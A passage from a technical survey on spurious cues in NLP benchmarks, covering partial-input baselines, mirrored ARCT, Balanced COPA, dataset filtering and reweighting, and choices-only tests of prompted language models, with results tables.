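To look for such patterns in real data, Feng and colleagues gave BERT the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% with both full sentences. They describe this as solving 15% of the "hard" items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which matches the net gain of 4.5 points as a share of the 29.9 points that model missed. One such item has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise about a boy smiling at a camera. Given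 only the word "camera" from the premise, BERT answered contradiction, apparently because children who look at cameras in SNLI's captions are usually smiling.

Feng and colleagues call the extra word an artifact because it is useless to people. That is convincing for "camera" but less so for another of their examples, where the last noun, "train", comes from a premise about a boy playing with his toy train and the hypothesis is that he is playing with toys. "Train" is real, though not conclusive, evidence that this hypothesis is true. Some of the 4.5 points may therefore come from legitimate use of the premise.

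A dataset can contain spurious cues even when models given only part of the input fail on it. On McCoy and colleagues' HANS test, BERT followed the rule that shared words mean entailment. This rule requires comparing the two sentences, so a model that sees only one of them cannot use it. Feng and colleagues also point to SWAG, whose creators chose its wrong answers to defeat partial-input classifiers. BERT then solved the dataset easily with the full input.

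### Why a high score does not convict a model

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares a model to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if the examples omit necessary information, but may still learn the task properly if they are complete.

One study tested whether a model relies on cues in the hypothesis by fine-tuning RoBERTa on SNLI. RoBERTa scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. The researchers then selected test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, since these items probably contained a cue. They rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, but kept the hypothesis the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts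 a premise in which she is walking the ox in a lush green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction".

They edited 50 items for each of the six possible changes of label. This is how often RoBERTa gave the new correct label:

| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
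|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

The average is 73%, so RoBERTa used the premise. A word-based classifier that also saw both sentences scored only 16%, which suggests that the edits had not introduced obvious new cues. Srikanth and Rudinger edited another 300 items from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa scored about 75% on those.

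Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy on the edited items as consistently above 70%, but this isn't true of neutral items that became entailments. RoBERTa still answered neutral on many of those. Cues may be part of the reason, because writers of neutral hypotheses tend to add details, and these stay in the hypothesis when the premise is edited to confirm them. The edited items may also require harder inferences. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the models can overcome cues in many cases but not all.

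Elazar and colleagues automated the approach to apply it to ten datasets. They replaced each premise with a random one from another item. A pair of unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral, so a model that had answered entailment or contradiction should change its answer. They define the model's attentiveness as the share of these answers that change. They checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand and found that the assumption mostly held. They left out SNLI, where neutral was the right label for only 70% of swapped pairs, because its captions often describe similar people.

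On MultiNLI, 11 of 12 fine-tuned models had an attentiveness between 64% and 82%. The twelfth had 47%, but it had not learned the task well. Among the more capable models, then, roughly a fifth to a third of the entailment and contradiction answers stayed the same without the premise that was supposed to justify them. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, all 12 models had an attentiveness of at least 97%, although models that saw only part of the input did very well on it. A strong partial-input score was therefore a poor predictor of how a model with the full input would behave.

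Ordinary accuracy was also a poor guide to attentiveness. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labelled neutral to the training data of T5, another pre-trained model, its attentiveness on MultiNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. As the number of worked examples in GPT-3's prompt rose from none to nine, its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7% to 77.4%, but its attentiveness fell from 93% to 62%.

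High attentiveness is only a minimum requirement, because a model can use the premise in a way the task doesn't intend. The researchers note that a model that equates shared words with entailment would score almost perfectly on attentiveness, since two sentences drawn at random rarely share many words.

### Easy and hard items in COPA

Another approach is to compare a model's scores on easy and hard items, as Gururangan and colleagues did for SNLI. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* does this for COPA. The researchers trained RoBERTa three times on the answers without the premises. They labelled the 190 test items that all three runs got right "Easy" and the other 310 "Hard". They then scored models that saw the premises, including an older system that measures how often words occur together in a large collection of text and that had no training on COPA:

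| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word association system | 75.3% | 69.0% | 6.3 |
| BERT | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 |
| RoBERTa | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 |

The researchers concluded that BERT relied on cues and that RoBERTa did not appear to. They also attributed BERT's improvement over the word association system almost entirely to the Easy items. But BERT answered about 16 more Easy items and 9 more Hard items correctly, so over a third of the improvement came from Hard items.

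The comparison relies on two assumptions that aren't quite right, that Easy items contain cues and that Hard items don't. The three runs averaged 59.6%, or 298 of the 500 items. All three got the 190 Easy items right, so each run got about 108 more from items on which the runs disagreed. If they were right half the time on those, there were about 216 of them, which leaves about 94 items that all three runs got wrong. A consistent preference unrelated to the right answer would be right about as often as it was wrong. So the runs perhaps got half of the Easy items right by luck, and the Hard group includes many items whose cues point to the wrong answer.

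The comparison also assumes that Easy and Hard items are otherwise equally difficult. The word association system casts doubt on this, because it could not have learned cues from COPA's training items, yet its gap is as large as RoBERTa's. The gap also depends on how close a model is to a perfect score. BERT and RoBERTa both made errors 1.75 times as often on Hard items as on Easy ones, so the two models do not differ by that measure.

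### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples

*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) helps to separate difficulty from learned cues by testing prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns a task into filling in a blank. For natural language inference, RoBERTa fills a blank between the premise and the hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Because this resembles its pre-training, RoBERTa can learn the task from very few examples, which gives it less opportunity to pick up a dataset's cues.

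On COPA, they varied the number of training examples and used the same Easy and Hard groups:

| Training examples | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 1.7 |
| 16 | 77.0% | 77.4% | −0.4 |
| 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 0.9 |
| 64 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 2.1 |
| 96 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 84.6% | 80.0% | 4.6 |

With up to 32 training examples, RoBERTa scored about the same on the two groups. The gap opened as it was trained on more of COPA, as expected if it was learning cues from the training items. This makes it harder to attribute the 6.3-point gap after full fine-tuning to difficulty alone, and suggests that RoBERTa uses COPA's cues to some extent.

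RoBERTa still relied on shared words when it was trained on only a few examples. After training on 16 MultiNLI pairs for each of the three labels, it was right on 98.7% of the HANS pairs where shared words gave the correct answer and on 7.4% of those where they did not. In only 0.6% of all MultiNLI pairs does every word of the hypothesis occur in the premise, so most samples of 48 pairs would contain none of these. RoBERTa must have acquired the tendency in pre-training or inferred it from pairs with partial overlap. When Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words of the HANS pairs whose correct label was entailment, producing premises such as "The doctor by the president advised was", RoBERTa still answered entailment for about 90% of them.

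Kavumba and colleagues also report that RoBERTa scored 90.1% when trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses alone, which looks like an error. Elazar and colleagues' best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%, and in their study the larger version of RoBERTa scored 90.1% with both sentences, so Kavumba and colleagues' model was most likely given the premises too. They used its answers to divide MultiNLI into items with and without cues in the hypothesis, and the prompt-based model scored 69.5% on items with cues and 38.6% on items without. If the hypothesis-only model was in fact given the premises, this gap shows only that items that are hard for one RoBERTa model are hard for another. Their hypothesis-only score for SNLI, 71.9%, agrees with other studies. On that dataset, the prompt-based model scored 82.2% on items with cues and 67.1% on items without.

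### Single words as input

The one-word inputs that Gardner and colleagues gave to ALBERT test a trained model directly. For each word, they averaged the results of two inputs, one with the word as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and one the other way round. They also tested RoBERTa after fine-tuning on RTE, an older inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. The table shows how much more probability the models gave to a label for the 50 words most strongly associated with it than for the 50 least associated:

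| Model and dataset | Label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, SNLI | entailment | 14.7 |
| ALBERT, SNLI | contradiction | 12.5 |
| ALBERT, SNLI | neutral | 7.9 |
| RoBERTa, RTE | entailment | 2.2 |

Gardner and colleagues think that RTE's size explains the smaller effect.

One-word inputs are unnatural, but equally so for both groups of words. The difference is therefore good evidence that the models had learned the associations, but not that the associations determine the models' answers to complete items.

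### Moving a cue

The most direct test is to change the cue in a complete item without changing the correct answer. Xu and Gao could do this with the agent logs because the cue was the position where the reasoning stopped. Another language model filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, so the reasoning continued to step 30, the last in the log, and the faulty step stayed where it was.

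After the change, GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0. Of the 361 answers in which the two models had correctly chosen the step where the reasoning stopped, none moved to step 30. The benchmark had therefore been testing these two models on something other than its almost perfect cue.

The fine-tuned judges did depend on the cue. Xu and Gao had trained two small open models, each with two random starting points:

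| Judge | Points lost when the reasoning continued |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 4.5 |
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 9.0 |

The last two rows are controls, because the added text could lower a judge's score for reasons unrelated to the cue. The original Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points. The classifier, which processes each step separately and so cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points. The added text itself therefore explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses.

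Xu and Gao also measured how often an answer moved with the cue. For every fine-tuned judge, at most 8.4% of the answers moved to step 30, but every answer that became wrong landed after the faulty step, usually near the end of the log. The judges depended on the pattern behind the rule "choose the last step with reasoning" without having learned the rule itself. Counting only the answers that matched the rule would have missed that dependence.

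## Mirrored datasets and what they remove

Xu and Gao moved a cue and left the correct answer where it was. Mirroring instead keeps the words that act as cues and changes which answer is correct.

ARCT is easy to mirror because the wrong warrant in each item makes the reason support the opposite claim. If the claim becomes its own opposite, the wrong warrant becomes the right one. For every item in the validation and test splits, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated, the reason and both warrants unchanged, and the correct answer swapped. This is the Google item, with its warrants shortened:

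| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Correct warrant | Rivals do not redirect to Google | Rivals all redirect to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rivals all redirect to Google | Rivals do not redirect to Google |

Most of the negated claims already existed in the dataset, because ARCT has two opposing claims for each debate. A native English speaker wrote the rest. The copies doubled the test split from 444 items to 888.

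### Why no cue in the warrants survives

For any cue k in the original data, let a be the number of items in which k occurs only in the correct warrant, and b the number in which it occurs only in the wrong one. The cue's applicability is a + b, its productivity is a/(a + b) and its coverage is (a + b)/n.

In the mirrored copies the two warrants trade places, so k occurs only in the correct warrant b times and only in the wrong one a times. For the originals and copies together:

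- Applicability: (a + b) + (b + a) = 2(a + b)
- Productivity: (a + b) / 2(a + b) = 1/2
- Coverage: 2(a + b) / 2n = (a + b)/n

Every cue that applies to any item therefore has a productivity of exactly one half, and its coverage stays the same. In the mirrored test split, "not" still covers 77% of items, or about 684, but it points to the correct warrant in exactly half of them, so its accuracy gain falls from 1.5 points to zero.

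The reason and the warrants are identical in an item and its copy, so any fixed rule that ignores the claim chooses the same warrant both times and is right exactly once. This holds whether the rule uses single words, bigrams, length, the plausibility of the warrants, or any combination of these that a neural network might learn.

BERT's results fit the proof. When it was given only the warrants, or the warrants and the reason, no run scored above 50.2% on the mirrored test set, two items more than half. With the full input, the median run scored 50.5% and the best 53.3%, compared with 71.2% and 77.0% on the original test set. The best of 20 random guessers would also score about 53% on the mirrored set's 888 items.

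If the median run still got about 71% of the original items right, it must have got only about 30% of the copies right. That is what one would expect of a model that picks the same warrant whatever the claim is. (The two sets of runs may not be strictly comparable, because Niven and Kao also used mirrored items to decide when to stop training.)

### What mirroring leaves in place

A model can beat 50% on mirrored ARCT only by using the claim, but it can do so without understanding the argument. Niven and Kao report in a footnote that BERT scored above chance when they both trained and tested it on mirrored data. They attribute this to statistical patterns that hold across claims and warrants together, but give no figures.

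The Google example shows how such a pattern could survive. Suppose a model chooses the warrant with "not" when the claim contains "not", and otherwise chooses the one without it. This rule is right on the original Google item. It is also right on the copy, where neither the claim nor the correct warrant contains "not". When the rule fails on an item, it also fails on the copy. If negating a claim always adds or removes a "not", mirroring does not change the rule's productivity.

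Niven and Kao trained on the original items and tested on the mirrored ones, so that patterns that helped in training would not help in the test. (The caption of their results table describes the training data as mirrored too, but the text and the footnote contradict it.) This makes 53% a fair measure of what BERT had learned from the original ARCT, but not of what it could have learned, since when a model can get most of its training score from the warrants, training does little to make it learn anything else.

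Habernal and colleagues had earlier done the opposite, training on a mirrored set and testing on the original test set, and their models performed at chance. They suspected that pairs of nearly identical items were too hard for their simple networks.

### Later scores on mirrored ARCT

Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, reran six systems from the 2018 competition on the mirrored data. Five scored between 46.6% and 52.3%, including the winner, GIST, which fell from 71.4% to 50.0%. The sixth, NLITrans, which reused what it had learned from natural language inference data, scored 55.5%.

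Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested models on ARCT without training on it. They joined the reason, one warrant and the claim into one passage, used the model to calculate each word's probability given the others, and chose the warrant that gave the higher average. The larger RoBERTa scored 54.3% on the original data and 59.9% on the mirrored data. It could not have learned cues from ARCT's training split, and a general preference for one kind of warrant does not raise accuracy on mirrored items. So the fit between claim and warrant must have affected its choices, though that fit could be as superficial as two negations that sound natural together.

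Fine-tuned models then did much better. Branco and colleagues used the mirrored version throughout and averaged five runs of each model:

| Model | Training on ARCT | Original test items only | Mirrored test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIST, rerun | yes | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT, median run | original items | 71.2% | 50.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | none | 54.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | mirrored items | – | 54.0% |
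| T5-large | mirrored items | – | 74.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | mirrored items | – | 81.5% |

The 2019 result therefore no longer describes what language models can do on this test. RoBERTa's accuracy of 81.5% means it got both halves of at least 63% of the pairs right, whereas a model that ignored the claim would get no pair fully right. People with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9% on the original items.

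It is less clear whether RoBERTa followed the arguments. Branco and colleagues also found that models did nearly as well on ARCT when part of the input was missing. The missing part must have been the reason, since a model without the claim cannot beat 50%. They treat this as a sign of shortcuts, and RoBERTa had trained on the kind of data that Niven and Kao warned about. But a person could often answer correctly without the reason too. Someone who knows what a monopoly is can match "Google is a harmful monopoly" with "All other search engines redirect to Google" without being told that people can avoid Google.

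No one appears to have published a score for a current prompted model on mirrored ARCT. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-4.1 and ten open models on 46 tasks, including ARCT, but it cites the original data and lists the input as a claim and two warrants. A good score could therefore still come partly from cues in the warrants.

### Balanced COPA

COPA can't be mirrored by negating a sentence. If the premise is "The stain came out of the shirt" and the candidate causes are "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt", then denying that the stain came out doesn't make patching the cause. For *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, five fluent English speakers therefore wrote a new premise for each of the 500 training items, such as "The shirt did not have a hole anymore". They were told to stay close to the original premise in wording,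 length and style, and to avoid any direct association between the premise and the right answer. The resulting dataset, Balanced COPA, has 1,000 training items, and the proof for ARCT applies to its answers.

To check the new items, the researchers gave crowd workers 100 original and 100 mirrored ones, with three workers for each. The majority answer was right on all the original items and on 97% of the mirrored ones. The workers agreed with each other less often on the mirrored items, some of which depend on a single detail. For example, "I received a package in the mail" leads to curiosity, while "I received someone's package in the mail" leads to a trip to the post office.

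The test set was still the original COPA, with the Easy and Hard groups from the earlier comparison. The researchers also trained on half of Balanced COPA, to separate the effect of balance from that of having twice as many items:

| Model | Training items | Easy | Hard | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8% | 72.8% | 4.0 |
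| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% | −0.1 |

Balanced training closed the gap for both models, so the gap came mostly from cues in the training items rather than from extra difficulty in the Hard group. This applies to RoBERTa too, although the paper concludes that RoBERTa did not appear to use cues.

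The paper also says that balanced training improved accuracy on Hard items even when the training set was kept at 500 items. The gains were 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, while the scores of individual runs varied by two or three points. Balanced training clearly removed the bonus on Easy items. The higher scores on Hard items with 1,000 training items could be due to the extra data alone.

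BERT still scored 74.5% overall after training on data in which no feature of the answers alone could help. So it had some ability to connect causes with effects, and the cues in COPA had added only a few points to its score. Niven and Kao had reached a much stronger conclusion, that BERT had learned nothing about arguments.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the contrast. COPA is an easier task, on which a system based on word associations reaches 71.4% accuracy, and BERT is known to be poor at detecting negation, which is all that separates an ARCT claim from its mirrored copy. BERT's pre-training also helped it on COPA, because part of that training was to judge whether one sentence plausibly follows another. Using that ability, the smaller BERT chose the right answer 66.4% of the time with no training on COPA.

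The two experiments also differ in design. The ARCT experiment trained BERT on data with cues and tested it on data without them. The Balanced COPA experiment trained it on data without useful cues and tested it on data that still contained them. The first design shows how much a model has come to depend on cues, and the second shows what it can learn when cues don't help. The second design would probably have given a less negative result on ARCT too, since models trained on mirrored ARCT beat chance.

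### Small edits

Mirroring is a special case of a general method in which people make small changes to existing items and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this method removes single-word cues from the edited items. They define the edit sensitivity, s, as the probability that an edit changes the label, given that the edited item contains a certain word.

The central idea is easiest to see for a word that the edit leaves alone, in a task with two labels. Suppose a share p of the items with the word are positive, and an edit changes the label with probability s whatever the label was. The share of positive items after editing is:

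p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If s is 1/2, the new label is effectively random, so p′ is 1/2 for every value of p. If p is 0.8 and the edits rarely change the label, say with s at 0.1, then p′ is 0.74 and most of the cue remains. With the same p, if every edit changes the label, p′ is 0.2 and the edited items have the opposite bias. The mirrored half of ARCT has this opposite bias, and the full dataset is balanced because it keeps the original items alongside the mirrored copies.

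Gardner and colleagues prove a broader version that allows the edit to add or remove words. An edited dataset is free of a single-word cue only if the original data had no bias for that word, or s, the probability that an edit changes the label, is 1/2, or every edit adds the word where it was absent and removes it where it was present. In the first case there is no bias to remove, and the third would produce nonsense. They therefore advise aiming for edits that change the label about half the time.

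They compared this with edits that other researchers had made to two datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity across words was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were significantly associated with "yes", but almost none in the edited questions were. In a set of IMDb film reviews, every edit had changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals.

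The proof assumes that a label change is independent of which words are edited, which Gardner and colleagues admit is unrealistic for edits that people make. In the film reviews, for example, the natural way to turn a positive review into a negative one is to replace "amazing" with something like "awful". The label and the word change together, so "awful" still ends up in a negative review. Mirrored ARCT and Balanced COPA avoid this problem because their editors did not change the answers.

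### Filtering and discounting

Researchers can also remove items from a dataset instead of adding them. In adversarial filtering, they train a model on the dataset and discard the items it solves easily. *HellaSwag* and several other benchmarks used versions of this method. Researchers designed one version, AFLite, to find and remove any artifact in crowdsourced commonsense problems. WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, is one of the filtered datasets.

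Schwartz and Stanovsky list what happened to such datasets within a year or two of their release:

| Dataset | Early baseline | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSWAG | 47% | 93% |
| αNLI | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

They interpret this as an arms race in which each new filter is followed by a larger model that finds subtler correlations. The scores alone don't establish that, because a model that had become better at the task would also score higher. The scores do show that an item hard for the filtering model may be easy for its successor.

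Filtering can remove many cues at once. Gardner and colleagues found that SNLI items an earlier study had classified as ambiguous for a model contained far fewer words significantly associated with a label than a random sample of the same size. The reduction affected both common words with slightly uneven labels and words with the most extreme imbalances. But when a cue is nearly perfect, as "nobody" is in SNLI, removing the items that contain it also removes the word from the dataset.

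A third approach keeps all the items and gives those with strong cues less influence on training. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, first trained a small model on SNLI's hypotheses alone. Each training pair then received a weight that depended on how confident that model was in its answer:

weight = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε)

The very small constant ε prevents division by zero. A pair on which the hypothesis-only model is 90% confident gets a weight of about 1.2, and one on which it is 40% confident gets about 4.0. The full model scored 89.1% on SNLI when trained with these weights, compared with 89.3% with ordinary training. With the weights, its answers matched the hypothesis-only model's 45.0% of the time, down from 49.9%.

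A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right, so interpreting that drop requires the hypothesis-only model's accuracy. Mathew gives two figures for it, 57.7% and 45.8%. The first can't be right here, because two models that are correct on 57.7% and 89.1% of the same items must both be correct on at least 46.8% of them, so they could not agree on only 45.0%. If the second is right, the weighted model agreed with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect model would, which is a good result. But the hypothesis-only model was then a weak cue detector, since other researchers reached 67% to 72% on SNLI without the premises, and the weights would have missed many of the cues.

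Another drawback of the formula is that it uses only the biased model's confidence, not whether its answer was correct. An entailed hypothesis containing "nobody" is the best evidence against the cue, yet this method reduces its influence as much as that of an ordinary contradiction. Product-of-experts training in its usual form avoids this problem. It multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so a confident wrong answer from the biased model leaves the main model with more to correct.

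### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can't succeed as a general solution, because it removes either too little or too much. Their example of too little is a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so every word has a productivity of one half. A model could learn what the words mean, but it could also memorise that "very good" is positive and "not good" is negative. A model that memorised the pairs would probably label "not very good" positive, and it would have to guess the label when given only "good". If single-word correlations count as spurious because context can reverse them, then correlations with word pairs and longer phrases should count too, since sarcasm can reverse a whole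 sentence.

Their example of too much is the logical function XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

| First input | Second input | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither input predicts the result alone, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each row again with the opposite result, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if every combination of features is balanced, up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing removes all spurious correlations and leaves enough signal, or that a balancing method could find it.

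They also think fully balanced data would be undesirable, because a model trained on it would not learn the defaults that readers rely on, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. They would rather give models richer contexts, with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let them decline to answer when a text is unclear. They gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews a sentence that says only that a film had, to the writer's great surprise, turned out differently than expected. The model classified the sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the words that influenced it most. Finally, they suggest that researchers stop fine-tuning on large datasets and use few or no training examples.

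The XOR example is less damaging than it looks, because nobody has proposed balancing every combination. The XOR table has the same structure as the table of phrases, with "very" or "not" as one input and "good" or "bad" as the other. A reader who combines the words correctly gets all four phrases right, and one who relies on a single word gets only two, which is what Gardner and colleagues want from a test. A reader could still memorise the pairs, so the test also needs phrases that don't occur in training, such as "not very good".

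Mirrored datasets also show that a designer can choose a part of an item that should be useless without the rest, and balance feature combinations of every size within it. Mirrored ARCT does this for the reason and warrants, and the relation between the claim and the warrants still determines the answer. Balanced COPA does the same for its answers, and people got 97% of the new items right. Neither design removes every spurious correlation, as the patterns across claims and warrants show.

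Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models cope with new data. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should be prevented from learning as defaults. They also recommend that researchers focus on larger test sets, and their argument about defaults is not a reason to leave cues in those sets.

### When the cue belongs to the task

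All the cues so far come from writers' habits or the choice of source material. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a task in which cues arise from logic itself. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is kind"), some rules ("if kind and clever, then happy") and a query ("Alice is happy"), and a model has to decide whether the query follows. A program generates the problems from 150 adjectives whose ordinary meanings don't matter, so there are no annotators to leave artifacts.

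The number of rules is still a cue. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never makes a provable one unprovable, so a query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In one set of problems, the query was provable in 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand and showed that it could solve every problem requiring up to ten steps, so it had the capacity for the task. They then trained it in the ordinary way on problems generated by one of two methods. The first method chose facts and rules at random and worked out which queries followed. The second chose the answers at random and then looked for facts and rules to match. Both methods could produce every possible problem. These are the accuracies on problems that needed six steps:

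| Training problems | Tested on first method | Tested on second method |
|---|---|---|
| First method | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Second method | 69.2% | 99.0% |

A model that had learned the rules of logic would have done equally well on problems from both methods. Training BERT on a mixture of the two didn't solve the problem, since it then scored 95.6% on new problems from the mixture but 55.2% on problems from a slightly altered version of the second method.

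To test whether BERT was using the number of rules as a cue, the researchers discarded problems until half of the queries followed at each number of rules up to 80, while keeping the original mix of short and long problems. The model trained on the unbalanced problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced ones. Training on balanced problems raised the score on the second method's six-step problems by about 11 points, to 68.1%, but most of the failure remained.

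Removing several cues together quickly becomes expensive. If a share p of the problems with a certain feature have the more common answer, balancing keeps the 1 − p with the other answer and an equal number with the common one. The researchers therefore have to generate 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as they want to keep. The more features one combines, the closer p comes to 1:

| Features of the problem | Queries that follow | Problems needed per problem kept |
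|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| and an average rule length of about 2.7 | 97.5% | 20 |
| and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

(The average counts each fact as a rule of length one.) These are minimum figures, since other values of the same features may be less balanced. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features at once is not feasible, and that countless others may exist that nobody has thought of.

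However, mirroring could balance these particular features while discarding fewer problems. Each list of facts and rules could be paired with two queries, one that follows from it and one that doesn't. The number of facts, the number of rules and their average length would then be the same for both queries, so by the argument used for ARCT, none of these features could predict the answer. Lists from which everything follows would have to be dropped, but most of the others could be kept.

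Even this would not remove features that involve the query. A query is more likely to follow if many rules lead to it, and it never follows if it is not a fact and no rule leads to it. A model that counts those rules is using a statistical shortcut, but checking which rules lead to the query is also the first step of a proof.

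## Answering without the question in current benchmarks

BERT could learn to prefer warrants containing "not" from ARCT's training split, where the word had a productivity of 0.65. A model that is only prompted never trains on that split, so the figure no longer measures how strongly its training encouraged reliance on "not". The test split's figures still show how much accuracy the model would gain by relying on the word, but whether it does so depends on what it learned in pre-training, in instruction tuning or from worked examples in the prompt. Nobody can count the cues in all that material as Niven and Kao counted them in ARCT.

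Researchers mostly test prompted models with choices-only tests, which show the answer options and hide the question. Prompted models score well above chance on these tests, although they should score near chance if models learned cues only from a benchmark's own training split.

### How much the options give away

Chandak and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each, showing it only the options. Random guessing scores 10%. The model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after they fine-tuned it on the options of other items. It was therefore 13 points above chance without fine-tuning, compared with 31 points after it.

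The fine-tuned score is a better measure of how much information the options contain, and the prompted score of how much a model can use unprepared. These are the fine-tuned scores for six benchmarks. The last column allows for lucky guesses, as in the earlier calculation for SNLI:

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Items given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
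| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (cleaned subset of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong ones. The share of items whose answer can be identified from the options alone nearly doubled, although some of the questions also changed. GoldenSwag's items were selected to have fewer flaws. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned classifier does better. A benchmark that seems cleaner when tested with prompted models can therefore still contain patterns that a trained model can learn.

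Choices-only tests of prompted models began with Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They tested four open models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most frequent answer. The largest margin was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag. The prompts contained 5 to 25 worked examples, so the models still had a tiny training set to learn from.

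Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, removed the examples. They gave twelve models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, and told them to use any strategy necessary. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. They also compared answers given immediately with answers given after written reasoning. These are the results for six of the models, with a chance level of 25%:

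| Model | ARC, immediate | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, immediate | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

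Reasoning significantly improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When the models also had the question, reasoning helped in most combinations. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its reasoning much longer but improved its choices-only accuracy only slightly.

As with other partial-input tests, these scores don't show how the models answer when they have the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models were much more accurate with the question, so they were not relying on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately, so cues in the options could account for much of their ordinary score on that benchmark. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when the models reasoned before answering.

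### Cues, inference or memory

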